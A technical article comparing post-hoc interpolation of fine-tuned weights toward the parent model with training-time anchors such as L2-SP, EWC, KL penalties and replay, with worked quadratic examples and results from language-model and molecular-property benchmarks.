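# Interpolating a fine-tuned model back toward its parent, compared with anchoring it to the parent during training

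## Two ways to keep a fine-tuned model close to its parent

Fine-tuning takes an already trained neural network, the parent, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples to give it a new skill or style. The resulting model, the derivative, usually does the new task better than the parent but often does other things worse. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on harmless school maths problems. The derivative complied with 66% of harmful requests.

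The maths problems did not involve harmful requests. The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to tasks sharing weights, so that training on a new task changes weights that matter for an old one. The fine-tuning loss counts errors only on the new examples, so it does not penalise an update that ruins something else.

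Capability and safety need to be measured separately, because a model can lose one and keep the other. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks and tested it on nine older abilities. Most of the losses were on tests that require the model to write something (code, mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmful prompts). Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense changed less. A developer who checked only a general-knowledge exam could therefore miss a collapse in refusals. However, most of the nine scores rose and fell together as the training settings varied, though by different amounts.

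There are two broad ways to keep a fine-tuned model close to its parent. One is to train without constraint and then mix the parent's weights back in. The other is to hold the model near the parent during training. In the formulas below, $\theta_0$ is the parent's weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned model's weights, $\theta$ is the weights during training, and $L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ is the loss on the new task.

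### Mixing the parent back in afterwards

Post-hoc interpolation is a weighted average, taken weight by weight:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing coefficient α is the derivative's share, so α = 0 gives the parent and α = 1 the derivative. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) used this form for image classifiers in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, under the name WiSE-FT. Interpolation can also be written as the parent's weights plus α times the task vector, which is the derivative's weights minus the parent's. Crisostomi (2026) develops a theory of task vectors in *Model Merging*. An α between 0 and 1 keeps the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights but reduces the distance.

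It is a little surprising that interpolation works, because neural networks are not linear in their weights, and the midpoint between two networks trained from separate random starts does no better than guessing. But a parent and its derivative share a training history, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. This result comes from the models they tested and isn't guaranteed to hold for a derivative whose weights have moved far from the parent's.

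A related method, MagMax, also works on finished weights but doesn't interpolate between parent and derivative. Alssum and colleagues start from the base model before safety training and compute two task vectors, one to the safety-aligned parent and one to the derivative. For each weight, they keep the entry with the larger magnitude, then scale the result and add it to the base model.

### Holding the model near the parent during training

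The simplest anchor is L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommend it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning. The trainer minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The pull toward the parent grows in proportion to the distance from it. Ordinary weight decay has the same form but pulls every weight toward zero, which is an arbitrary target for a fine-tuned model. Values of λ don't carry over directly between papers. Wortsman and colleagues, for instance, leave out the factor of one half.

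Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, gives each weight its own stiffness:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice it is the average squared gradient of the parent's log-likelihood on old data, and it is large when a small change in that weight would noticeably alter the predictions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. With old data $D_A$ and new data $D_B$,

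$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the new-task loss with its sign flipped. The second term contains all the information from the old data, but nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian centred on the parent, narrow for weights with a large $F_i$ and wide for the rest. L2-SP is the case where every $F_i$ is equal.

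In the EWC paper's test, a series of tasks built from scrambled images of handwritten digits, a uniform penalty preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, while EWC allowed it to retain the first and learn the second. Estimating importance can take little data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) needed only 200 samples on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. The "old task" is harder to define for a general-purpose language model, and the choice of data determines which abilities EWC protects most strongly.

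Two models can differ a lot in their weights and little in their behaviour, or the reverse. The KL penalty therefore constrains outputs:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over outputs for input $x$. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the model puts probability on outputs that were unlikely under the parent.

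Some evidence suggests that changes in a model's outputs track forgetting better than changes in its weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic fit reached an R² of 0.71. Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights drifted, using three norms, and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. Neither result comes from testing a penalty, and a quantity can predict forgetting without being a good one to penalise.

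The penalty also takes extra compute, because it requires keeping a copy of the reference model. Mistral, a French AI company, dropped it when training its Magistral reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the model diverged substantially anyway and that the extra compute was not justified.

A distillation anchor is close kin. It makes the model match the parent's internal or raw outputs on chosen inputs, usually by squared error. Alssum and colleagues test two versions. One matches the last hidden state $h$, the vector from which the model computes its next-word scores, on the new task's own inputs:

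$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

The other, dark experience replay (DER), combines distillation with replay. It keeps a small buffer of old prompts together with the parent's logits $z$, which are its scores before conversion into probabilities. For each prompt $x$ drawn from the buffer, it adds $\lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$ to the training loss, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits.

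Plain replay mixes old examples into the new ones, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The old examples are often hard to get. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that pre-training data are rarely available for modern language models. Trainers then use substitutes, such as text that the parent generates. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replays the examples from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Another variant, A-GEM, uses stored examples only to check the gradient on the new task. If that gradient points against the gradient on the stored examples, A-GEM subtracts the conflicting component before updating the model.

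A trainer can combine anchors, and OpenAI did so in InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

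The reward $r$ comes from a model of human preferences, the β term is a KL penalty, and the γ term is replay. The penalty anchors the model to its immediate parent, a version fine-tuned on human demonstrations (the "SFT" model), while replay anchors it to the earlier pre-trained model by training on pre-training text. OpenAI's researchers added replay to repair losses on public language benchmarks that the penalty alone had not prevented, presumably because the penalty applies only on the prompts used in training.

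The last anchor averages weights as training proceeds. After step $k$ the running average is

$$\bar\theta_k = (1-\eta)\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_k, \qquad \bar\theta_0 = \theta_0$$

The parent's share of this average after $k$ steps is $(1-\eta)^k$. At η = 0.01, it falls to about 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300. Some trainers keep the average as the finished model. Others restart training from it every few steps. In the self-distillation method that Joshi and colleagues study, the averaged model serves as a teacher. It receives a worked answer in its prompt, and the model in training learns to match the teacher's word probabilities.

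Any of these can be combined with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the parent's weight matrices and trains only a small addition to each, so that a matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$, with $B$ and $A$ much thinner than $W_0$. This confines the change to a few directions without limiting how far the weights move along them. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six such parameter-efficient methods and finds that LoRA limits forgetting most consistently. LoRA is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, since Alssum and colleagues used it in the run that ended at 66%.

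### What each method requires

| Method | Parent's weights | Parent forward passes | Old data | Control of training | Main cost | Strength adjustable without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc interpolation | Yes | No | No | No | One weighted sum and one evaluation per α | Yes |
| L2-SP | Yes | No | No | Yes | A second copy of the weights in memory | No |
| EWC | Yes | Before training, with gradients | A sample | Yes | Importance estimates, and memory for them and for the parent | No |
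| KL penalty | Yes | At every step | No | Yes | An extra forward pass per batch | No |
| Distillation anchor | Yes | At every step, or once with stored outputs | Only for DER | Yes | Extra forward passes, or storage | No |
| Replay | Only to generate text | Only to generate text | Yes, or a substitute | Yes | More training text | No |
| Moving average | As starting point | No | No | Yes | A second copy of the weights in memory | Only from saved checkpoints |

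LoRA reduces several of these requirements. The frozen parent is already in memory, and switching off the addition $BA$ recovers it, so a KL penalty needs no second model. Interpolation only requires multiplying $BA$ by α.

The "control of training" column matters most to anyone who didn't train the derivative. They can download both models and interpolate between them in minutes, but using any anchor requires the trainer's cooperation before fine-tuning. Interpolation still requires tests of the old abilities to determine which α to keep.

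### Comparing them fairly

Every method here has a strength setting. With α = 0 or a very large λ, the developer gets back the parent, with no forgetting and no new learning. With α = 1 or λ = 0, the result is the unanchored fine-tuned model. The settings in between trace a trade-off curve of new-task score against retained ability, and comparing these curves shows which method retains more ability at the same new-task score. For a quadratic loss that curves equally in every direction, L2-SP and interpolation trace the same curve. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) draws such a curve for its penalty by varying λ, and *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) draws one for each method by varying the settings that control how much the model learns.

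Retention figures mean little unless the new-task scores are about equal. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on programming, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model complies with) was 8.7% with EWC and 46.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. But the EWC model solved only 8.5% of the coding problems, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model solved 20.7%.

Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, try to deal with this by comparing methods at similar loss on the new task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a question-answering task and reported each method at the setting whose new-task loss was closest to that of their own method, which penalizes changes in the geometry of the model's internal features. Forgetting here is the average change in loss on five other benchmarks. Lower is better in both columns.

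| Method | Forgetting | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Lin and Sun's penalty | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| Training only the top 16 layers | 0.404 | 0.924 |

Lin and Sun dismiss the last row because any method can avoid forgetting by not learning. The principle is right, but this row is a weaker example of it than they suggest. Training only the top layers gave a lower new-task loss than using no anchor, with half the forgetting, and its loss was only about 0.02 above those of EWC and L2-SP. We can't tell from this table whether it has a better trade-off curve between new-task loss and forgetting or is just at a different point on a similar one. The replay and EWC rows are also poor evidence about how those methods perform with old data, because both used 32 held-out sequences from the new task.

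Even when methods are compared at the same amount of forgetting, the result can depend on the amount chosen. Joshi and colleagues measured how much a model could gain on bar-exam questions within a fixed limit on forgetting. With a limit of 2 percentage points, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 8.6. With a limit of 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning still gained 7.3, but self-distillation gained 18.5.

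The unanchored baseline needs tuning too. In the same study, two unanchored fine-tuning runs on a tool-use task differed only in learning rate and batch size. The run with the lower learning rate scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. If an anchored run beats only the run with the higher learning rate, the anchor may have achieved nothing that a lower learning rate wouldn't.

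The two methods invite opposite errors in choosing the strength. With interpolation, trying twenty values of α takes only twenty evaluations, so researchers may be tempted to try them all on the test set and report the best, which can overstate the method's accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues report such a row, labelled "optimal α", beside the results for a fixed α = 0.5. ImageNet accuracy is 87.1% in the optimal row and 86.8% at α = 0.5, and average accuracy on five shifted versions of the test is 77.4% and 76.9%. But they pick the best α separately for each column, so the optimal row doesn't describe a single model. When the two accuracies are averaged, the best single α scores 81.9%, against 81.8% for α = 0.5. The overstatement is small here because the curve of accuracy against α is nearly flat around the middle. It could be much larger where the curve is steep.

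Trying twenty values of λ takes twenty training runs, so researchers may be tempted to try only one. This would compare a single anchored model, possibly a poorly tuned one, with the best of many interpolated models. Researchers can avoid this by choosing both λ and the interpolation strength on validation data not used for the final scores, as Li and colleagues did for L2-SP by cross-validation, and by reporting how many settings they tried for each method. They don't need to try every setting. For ordinary fine-tuning, Joshi and colleagues describe a binary search over learning rates that evaluates 4 configurations instead of the full sweep's 21. It found the same best setting as the full sweep on two of three tasks. On the third, its setting was 2.72 points worse on new-task gain and retention combined.

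## A loss simple enough to solve by hand, and a test on molecular models

L2-SP and interpolation coincide on a quadratic loss that curves equally in every direction, but real losses curve much more in some directions than in others. A quadratic with unequal curvatures is still easy to solve, and it shows where the two methods differ.

Let $x$ be the model's movement away from the parent, so that the parent sits at $x = 0$. Let $d$ be the movement that unanchored fine-tuning makes when it runs all the way to the minimum, which is the task vector. Choose axes along which the loss has no cross terms (the eigenvectors of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). If $h_i$ is the curvature along axis $i$, then

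$$L_{\text{new}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(x_i - d_i)^2$$

L2-SP adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$. The axes don't interact, so each has its own solution. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$h_i(x_i - d_i) + \lambda x_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i = \frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}\,d_i$$

Li and colleagues derive this result in an appendix to their L2-SP paper. With λ = 1, the anchored model moves 90% as far in a direction of curvature 9 as it would without the penalty, and half as far in a direction of curvature 1. Interpolation keeps the same fraction α of the unpenalized movement in both directions.

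A single training step shows why the fractions differ. With step size η, gradient descent on the L2-SP objective is

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_k + \eta\lambda\,\theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta_k)$$

The first two terms are a small interpolation toward the parent. L2-SP therefore interpolates too, but it does so at every step, and the new-task gradient pushes back against each interpolation, hardest along the steep directions. Post-hoc interpolation happens once, with no training afterwards. *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) analyses quadratic penalties in this way and finds that if ηλ is larger than 1, the step overshoots the parent, which can make training unstable. EWC is more prone to this because a single weight of very high importance can exceed the limit. To avoid the problem, the paper writes the interpolation into the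 update explicitly. Together with a new definition of importance, this raised average accuracy by 6.2% and lowered average forgetting by 4.5%.

### The same new-task loss, different damage to the parent

Take two directions, a free displacement of $d = (1, 1)$ and new-task curvatures of $(9, 1)$. With λ = 1, L2-SP stops at $(0.9, 0.5)$, where the new-task loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(9 \times 0.1^2 + 1 \times 0.5^2) = 0.17$$

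On the interpolation line both coordinates equal α, so the loss is $5(1-\alpha)^2$, which reaches 0.17 at α ≈ 0.816. The two models then have the same loss on the new task and can be compared on the old one. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) matches real models in much the same way. It sets a fine-tuning loss that every model under comparison can reach, then reports how well each still does on the pre-training data.

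Suppose the old loss is also quadratic, with its minimum at the parent and curvature $p_i$ along the same axes. Moving by $x$ then raises it by $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i x_i^2$. If the parent's curvatures are $(1, 9)$, the old task is sensitive exactly where the new one is not. L2-SP has moved only halfway in that sensitive direction, and the old loss rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 \times 0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.5^2) = 1.53$$

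Interpolation moves 0.816 in both directions and raises the old task's loss by 3.33. But if the parent's curvatures are $(9, 1)$, the order reverses, because L2-SP now moves farther in the direction where the old task is most sensitive. It raises the old task's loss by 3.77, compared with 3.33 for interpolation.

Replay of the old loss with weight μ uses information that neither of these methods has. It minimises $L_{\text{new}}(x) + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i p_i x_i^2$, and the same algebra gives

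$$x_i = \frac{h_i}{h_i+\mu p_i}\,d_i$$

The model moves less along axes where the old task is sensitive than along those where the new task is sensitive. The table compares the methods, each at the strength that brings the new-task loss to 0.17. It also includes early stopping, which is unanchored gradient descent with small steps, halted when the new-task loss reaches 0.17. After training time $t$, the run has covered $1 - e^{-h_i t}$ of the distance along axis $i$.

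| Rise in the parent's loss | Parent curvatures (1, 9) | (5, 5) | (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, α ≈ 0.816 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | 1.53 | 2.65 | 3.77 |
| Early stopping | 1.28 | 2.90 | 4.52 |
| Exact replay | 1.27 | 2.65 | 3.33 |

Exact replay is best or tied for best in every column because it minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. If another point had the same new-task loss and a lower old-task loss, its weighted sum would also be lower, so replay's solution would not be the minimum.

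L2-SP matches replay when the parent's loss curves equally in every direction, because $\mu p_i$ is then a constant, which serves as λ. Interpolation matches replay when the two sets of curvatures are proportional. If $p_i = c\,h_i$, the fraction kept in every direction is $\alpha = 1/(1+\mu c)$. Because the displacement here has a nonzero component along every axis, interpolation is optimal only in this case.

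These are instances of a known result in optimisation. The Pareto set contains the points where neither loss can fall without the other rising. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) shows that for convex quadratics, this set consists of the minima of the weighted sums. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) had already proved that with two objectives and proportional Hessians, it is the straight segment between their optima. In other cases the set may be curved, as *BONO-Bench* (2026) notes, and a straight line between parent and derivative then leaves the set.

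In linear regression with squared error, the curvature depends only on the inputs, not on the labels. Two tasks with the same inputs but different labels therefore have identical curvatures, and interpolating between their solutions is as good as replay. Tasks with quite different inputs, such as maths problems and harmful requests, are not guaranteed to have even proportional curvatures. The regression case is only a guide for deep networks, but it suggests that interpolation should compare best when the old and new tasks have similar inputs.

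EWC's importance $F_i$ estimates the parent's curvature, so EWC and replay have the same optimum if the estimates are exact and the axes are shared. In practice, EWC uses the individual weights as its axes and ignores how they interact. Li and colleagues tested the importance weighting on image classifiers fine-tuned on four new datasets. Models trained with L2-SP lost 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on the source task, and the weighted version reduced that drop by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Its accuracy on the new tasks was equal or up to 0.4 points lower. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small, and the researchers tuned the penalties for accuracy on the new task rather than for retention.

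### Averaging the path instead of its two ends

Averaging finished weights doesn't have to mean averaging only two models. If a trainer saves checkpoints along the way, a suitable average of them reproduces L2-SP. In the quadratic example the model at time $t$ is at $(1-e^{-h_i t})\,d_i$. Weighting each moment by $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ gives

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,(1-e^{-h_i t})\,d_i\,dt = \frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}\,d_i$$

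which is the L2-SP solution again. Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, establish the corresponding result for least squares trained on random samples. An average with geometrically decaying weights is asymptotically equivalent to ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging* (2020) extends the link to other losses that are smooth and strongly convex.

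One unanchored run with saved checkpoints can thus supply results for a whole range of λ, at least for losses of this kind. The weights decay, so the earliest checkpoints count most. The usual moving average gives recent steps the most weight, so the equivalence does not apply to it.

The two endpoints alone show how far each weight moved, but not whether the model moved quickly in a given direction and then stopped or moved slowly for the whole run. The intermediate checkpoints distinguish these cases, and the speed of movement reveals the curvature.

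### What the quadratic leaves out

In this model, interpolation can at best match exact replay. If it beats exact replay in an experiment, the cause must be something the quadratic omits.

Overfitting is an obvious candidate. The derivation treats the new-task loss as known, but a trainer has only a sample of examples, so the model that minimizes the training loss may perform poorly on new ones. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies this in a linear model with more parameters than data. It represents complete overfitting as regression without a penalty, and more restrained training, such as early stopping, as ridge regression. The paper argues that averaging the fine-tuned model with its parent recovers information lost through overfitting while preserving what the model learned in fine-tuning.

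Overfitting is a good reason to pull the fine-tuned model back toward its parent, but it's less clearly a reason to do so by interpolation. In ordinary linear regression, sampling noise shifts the estimated minimum most along the directions of lowest curvature, since the data constrain those least. L2-SP shrinks the model's displacement from its parent most along those same directions, while interpolation shrinks it by the same factor in every direction, reducing signal and noise in the same proportion.

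A second omission is that the curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights change. A penalised run may therefore take a different path from an unpenalised one and end in a different region, and averaging two networks may produce a combination of features that neither has. The derivation also assumes that fine-tuning reaches its minimum, though most runs stop earlier. A model from a short run has covered more of the distance to the minimum in steep directions than in flat ones, so interpolating it toward its parent combines early stopping with uniform shrinkage.

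The replay in the table is also idealised, because it uses the full old loss, with the correct weighting of everything the parent could do. A trainer who replays a few thousand examples of one old skill minimises a different sum, and the proof of optimality applies only to that skill.

### The KL penalty and mixed log-probabilities

When training maximises a reward under a KL penalty, by contrast, mixing the parent back in afterwards can be exactly equivalent to retraining with a stronger penalty.

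For a prompt $x$, the trainer wants the distribution over responses $y$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{parent}})$$

Define a candidate distribution

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{parent}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_\beta) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first is largest when π equals $\pi_\beta$. The candidate is therefore the optimum. In logarithms, the best model is the parent plus $r/\beta$, up to a constant.

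Now mix the log-probabilities of the parent and this optimum, giving the optimum a share $w$:

$$(1-w)\log\pi_{\text{parent}} + w\log\pi_\beta = \log\pi_{\text{parent}} + \frac{w}{\beta}\,r + \text{constant}$$

This is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/w. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and use it to build a method called DeRa.

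In a case with two possible responses, the parent gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. Training with β = 0.5 multiplies the second response's probability by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ before rescaling, so the optimum is about (0.351, 0.649). Mixing this optimum with the parent at $w = 0.5$ means taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each response and rescaling, which gives (0.595, 0.405). Training from scratch with β = 1 multiplies 0.2 by $e \approx 2.72$ and, after rescaling, gives the same result. An ordinary average of the probabilities would give the second response 0.424, so the match depends on mixing in logarithms.

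Mixing reproduces the anchored optimum here, but not for L2-SP on the quadratic loss, because the expected reward is linear in the probabilities. It has no curvature, so weakening the penalty only moves the log-probabilities further along the same line. L2-SP would behave the same way on a new-task loss with a constant slope $g$. The optimum would lie a distance $g/\lambda$ straight downhill from the parent, and halving that distance would be the same as doubling $\lambda$. The methods differ in the quadratic case because, as the penalty weakens, the model approaches its new-task minimum sooner in some directions than in others.

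This also limits the result to training on rewards, including methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same optimum from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log\pi$ on given answers, which is not linear in the probabilities, so a different equivalence holds. If the trainer replays the parent's own responses to the same prompts with weight $\gamma$, the ideal model is a weighted arithmetic average of probabilities, with weight $1/(1+\gamma)$ on the new answers and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ on the parent's.

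### From whole responses to tokens and weights

The proof is about probabilities of whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Adding up the mixed probabilities of every possible response is infeasible, so DeRa mixes the two models' logits and rescales at each token.

A small example shows what this loses. Suppose a response begins with A or B, and the parent gives each a probability of one half. B has only one continuation. A has two, one good and one bad, and they are equally likely under the parent. Let the reward multiply the probability of the good continuation of A by 9, the bad one by 1 and B by 5. Averaged over its two continuations, A also gains a factor of 5, so the trained model still begins with A half the time. Since both models give the first token the same probabilities, mixing them token by token leaves A at 50%.

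The exact mixture with $w = 0.5$ uses the square roots of those factors, which are 3, 1 and about 2.24. A's average is now 2, less than B's 2.24, so the correct probability of beginning with A is 47.2%. The token-by-token version differs because it rescales at the first token without accounting for how much the models disagree later. The error is small here, but it can arise at many points in a long response.

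In practice the approximation was good enough for choosing β. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a summarisation model with β = 0.1, used DeRa to imitate strengths from 0.01 to 0.2, and trained a separate model at each strength for comparison. When another language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 test posts, the mixed and retrained models generally had similar win rates. The models were also compared on how often they gave the human-preferred summary a higher probability, and there the gap widened when $w$ was above 1, where mixing extrapolates beyond the trained model.

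The researchers also applied the method to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained by DPO with β = 0.1. That training had lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from the parent's 36.5 to 12.7. Mixing at different values of $w$ indicated that halving the strength of the fine-tuning would hardly reduce chat quality, so they retrained with β = 0.2. The new model scored 30.0 on GSM8K, recovering nearly three quarters of the loss. Its chat score fell only from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 57.5 to 54.7, still well above the parent's 43.6. The default penalty had evidently been too weak for a user who cared about mathematics, and finding this out took only one set of mixing experiments and one extra training run.

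DeRa roughly doubles decoding time and memory, because both models must process every token. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by distilling the mixed distribution into a single model.

Interpolating the weights would avoid it too, but it is a further approximation. Write $f(\theta)$ for a logit and $\Delta$ for the task vector. If $f$ were linear in the weights between parent and derivative, interpolating the weights would give exactly the mixed logits. Keeping the next term of the Taylor series, the difference between them is

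$$f(\theta_0+\alpha\Delta) - \big[(1-\alpha)f(\theta_0)+\alpha f(\theta_0+\Delta)\big] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta^{\top}\nabla^2 f\,\Delta$$

The error is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, is greatest at α = 0.5, and grows with the square of the distance fine-tuning moved the weights. Weight interpolation should therefore approximate a stronger KL penalty best when the fine-tuned model is close to its parent. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that interpolating Zephyr's weights instead of its logits worked, but reduced performance.

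### Eight fine-tuning methods on molecules

*RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides a practical test of the difference between $h/(h+\lambda)$ and a uniform α. It compares eight ways of fine-tuning models that predict the properties of molecules, including unanchored training, interpolation, L2-SP and a distillation anchor on internal features. The benchmark covers six pre-trained models and twelve datasets. Eight datasets involve classification, such as whether a molecule is toxic or can enter the brain, and four involve regression, which means predicting a number such as a molecule's solubility.

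The benchmark measures only performance on the new task, so it doesn't show whether the models forget what they could do before. The parent matters here because it provides general knowledge when there are few new examples. The researchers fine-tuned on as few as 50 molecules and split the data in three ways: at random, by chemical scaffold (so that the test molecules have unfamiliar core structures) and by size.

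They used validation data to choose each method's strength, from nine values of α for interpolation and five values of λ, spaced by factors of ten, for L2-SP. The table shows results for Mole-BERT, a small network pre-trained on molecules without property labels, after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Each entry is a method's average rank among the eight methods across five classification or four regression datasets, and lower is better.

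| Task and split | No anchor | Interpolation | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, random | 4.20 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| Classification, scaffold | 4.80 | 2.20 | 2.60 |
| Classification, size | 4.80 | 5.80 | 2.20 |
| Regression, random | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Regression, scaffold | 3.25 | 4.50 | 2.75 |
| Regression, size | 4.00 | 5.75 | 1.25 |

Liu, Zou and colleagues conclude that interpolation suits classification and L2-SP suits regression. For Mole-BERT, L2-SP did better at regression with 50, 100 and 500 examples and on every split. The conclusion about classification holds on random and scaffold splits, but L2-SP did better when the test molecules differed in size from the training ones.

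Their explanation starts from the formula at the beginning of this section. Interpolation applies one coefficient to all the weights, while L2-SP in effect applies a different coefficient in each direction, set by the training loss. They argue that regression needs this finer adjustment. Whether a molecule is toxic may depend largely on whether it contains certain groups of atoms, whereas its exact solubility depends on its charge distribution, its flexibility and where hydrogen bonds can form.

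This is plausible for Mole-BERT, but the results for Graphium-Toy, another parent in the same benchmark, give a reason for doubt. Graphium-Toy was pre-trained on labelled molecular properties. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from the same regression datasets, interpolation ranked better than L2-SP on all three splits, with average ranks of 3.75, 4.25 and 3.75 against 5.25, 5.75 and 5.50. If regression itself required a separate coefficient for each direction, L2-SP should have kept the lead it had with Mole-BERT. The researchers report that weight-based methods were mediocre for parents of this type, and that anchoring the internal features worked better.

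The scoring may also contribute. The benchmark scores classification by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If interpolation shrinks or shifts all of a model's outputs uniformly, their order and the AUC stay the same. The benchmark scores regression by root-mean-square error, which penalizes such changes. Interpolation is particularly likely to cause them here because it mixes only the main network and attaches the fine-tuned model's final prediction layer, which was trained on unmixed features. Under L2-SP, the final layer trains together with the anchored network and can adjust to it. *RoFt-Mol* has no experiment that separates this explanation from the researchers' own. Refitting the final layer after interpolation would be a simple test.

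### A separate α for each layer

Liu, Zou and colleagues then tried to give interpolation some of L2-SP's flexibility without retraining. Their method, DWiSE-FT, uses a separate coefficient for each layer $i$:

$$\theta^{[i]} = (1-\alpha_i)\,\theta_0^{[i]} + \alpha_i\,\theta_1^{[i]}$$

It starts every $\alpha_i$ at the same value and adjusts them by gradient descent on the validation loss, leaving both sets of weights fixed. Mole-BERT has five layers, so it learns only five coefficients. In the two-direction example, this would reproduce L2-SP exactly if the steep and flat directions belonged to different layers, with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5, but would gain nothing if both directions lay within one layer.

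The next table gives the regression errors for Mole-BERT after fine-tuning on 50 examples. Lower is better.

| Split | Method | Solubility | Oil–water partition | Malaria drug efficacy | Photovoltaic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Interpolation | 1.384 | 1.212 | 1.276 | 2.410 |
| Random | L2-SP | 1.372 | 1.196 | 1.277 | 2.280 |
| Random | DWiSE-FT | 1.378 | 1.189 | 1.273 | 2.222 |
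| Scaffold | Interpolation | 1.842 | 1.177 | 1.162 | 2.454 |
| Scaffold | L2-SP | 1.699 | 1.086 | 1.162 | 2.331 |
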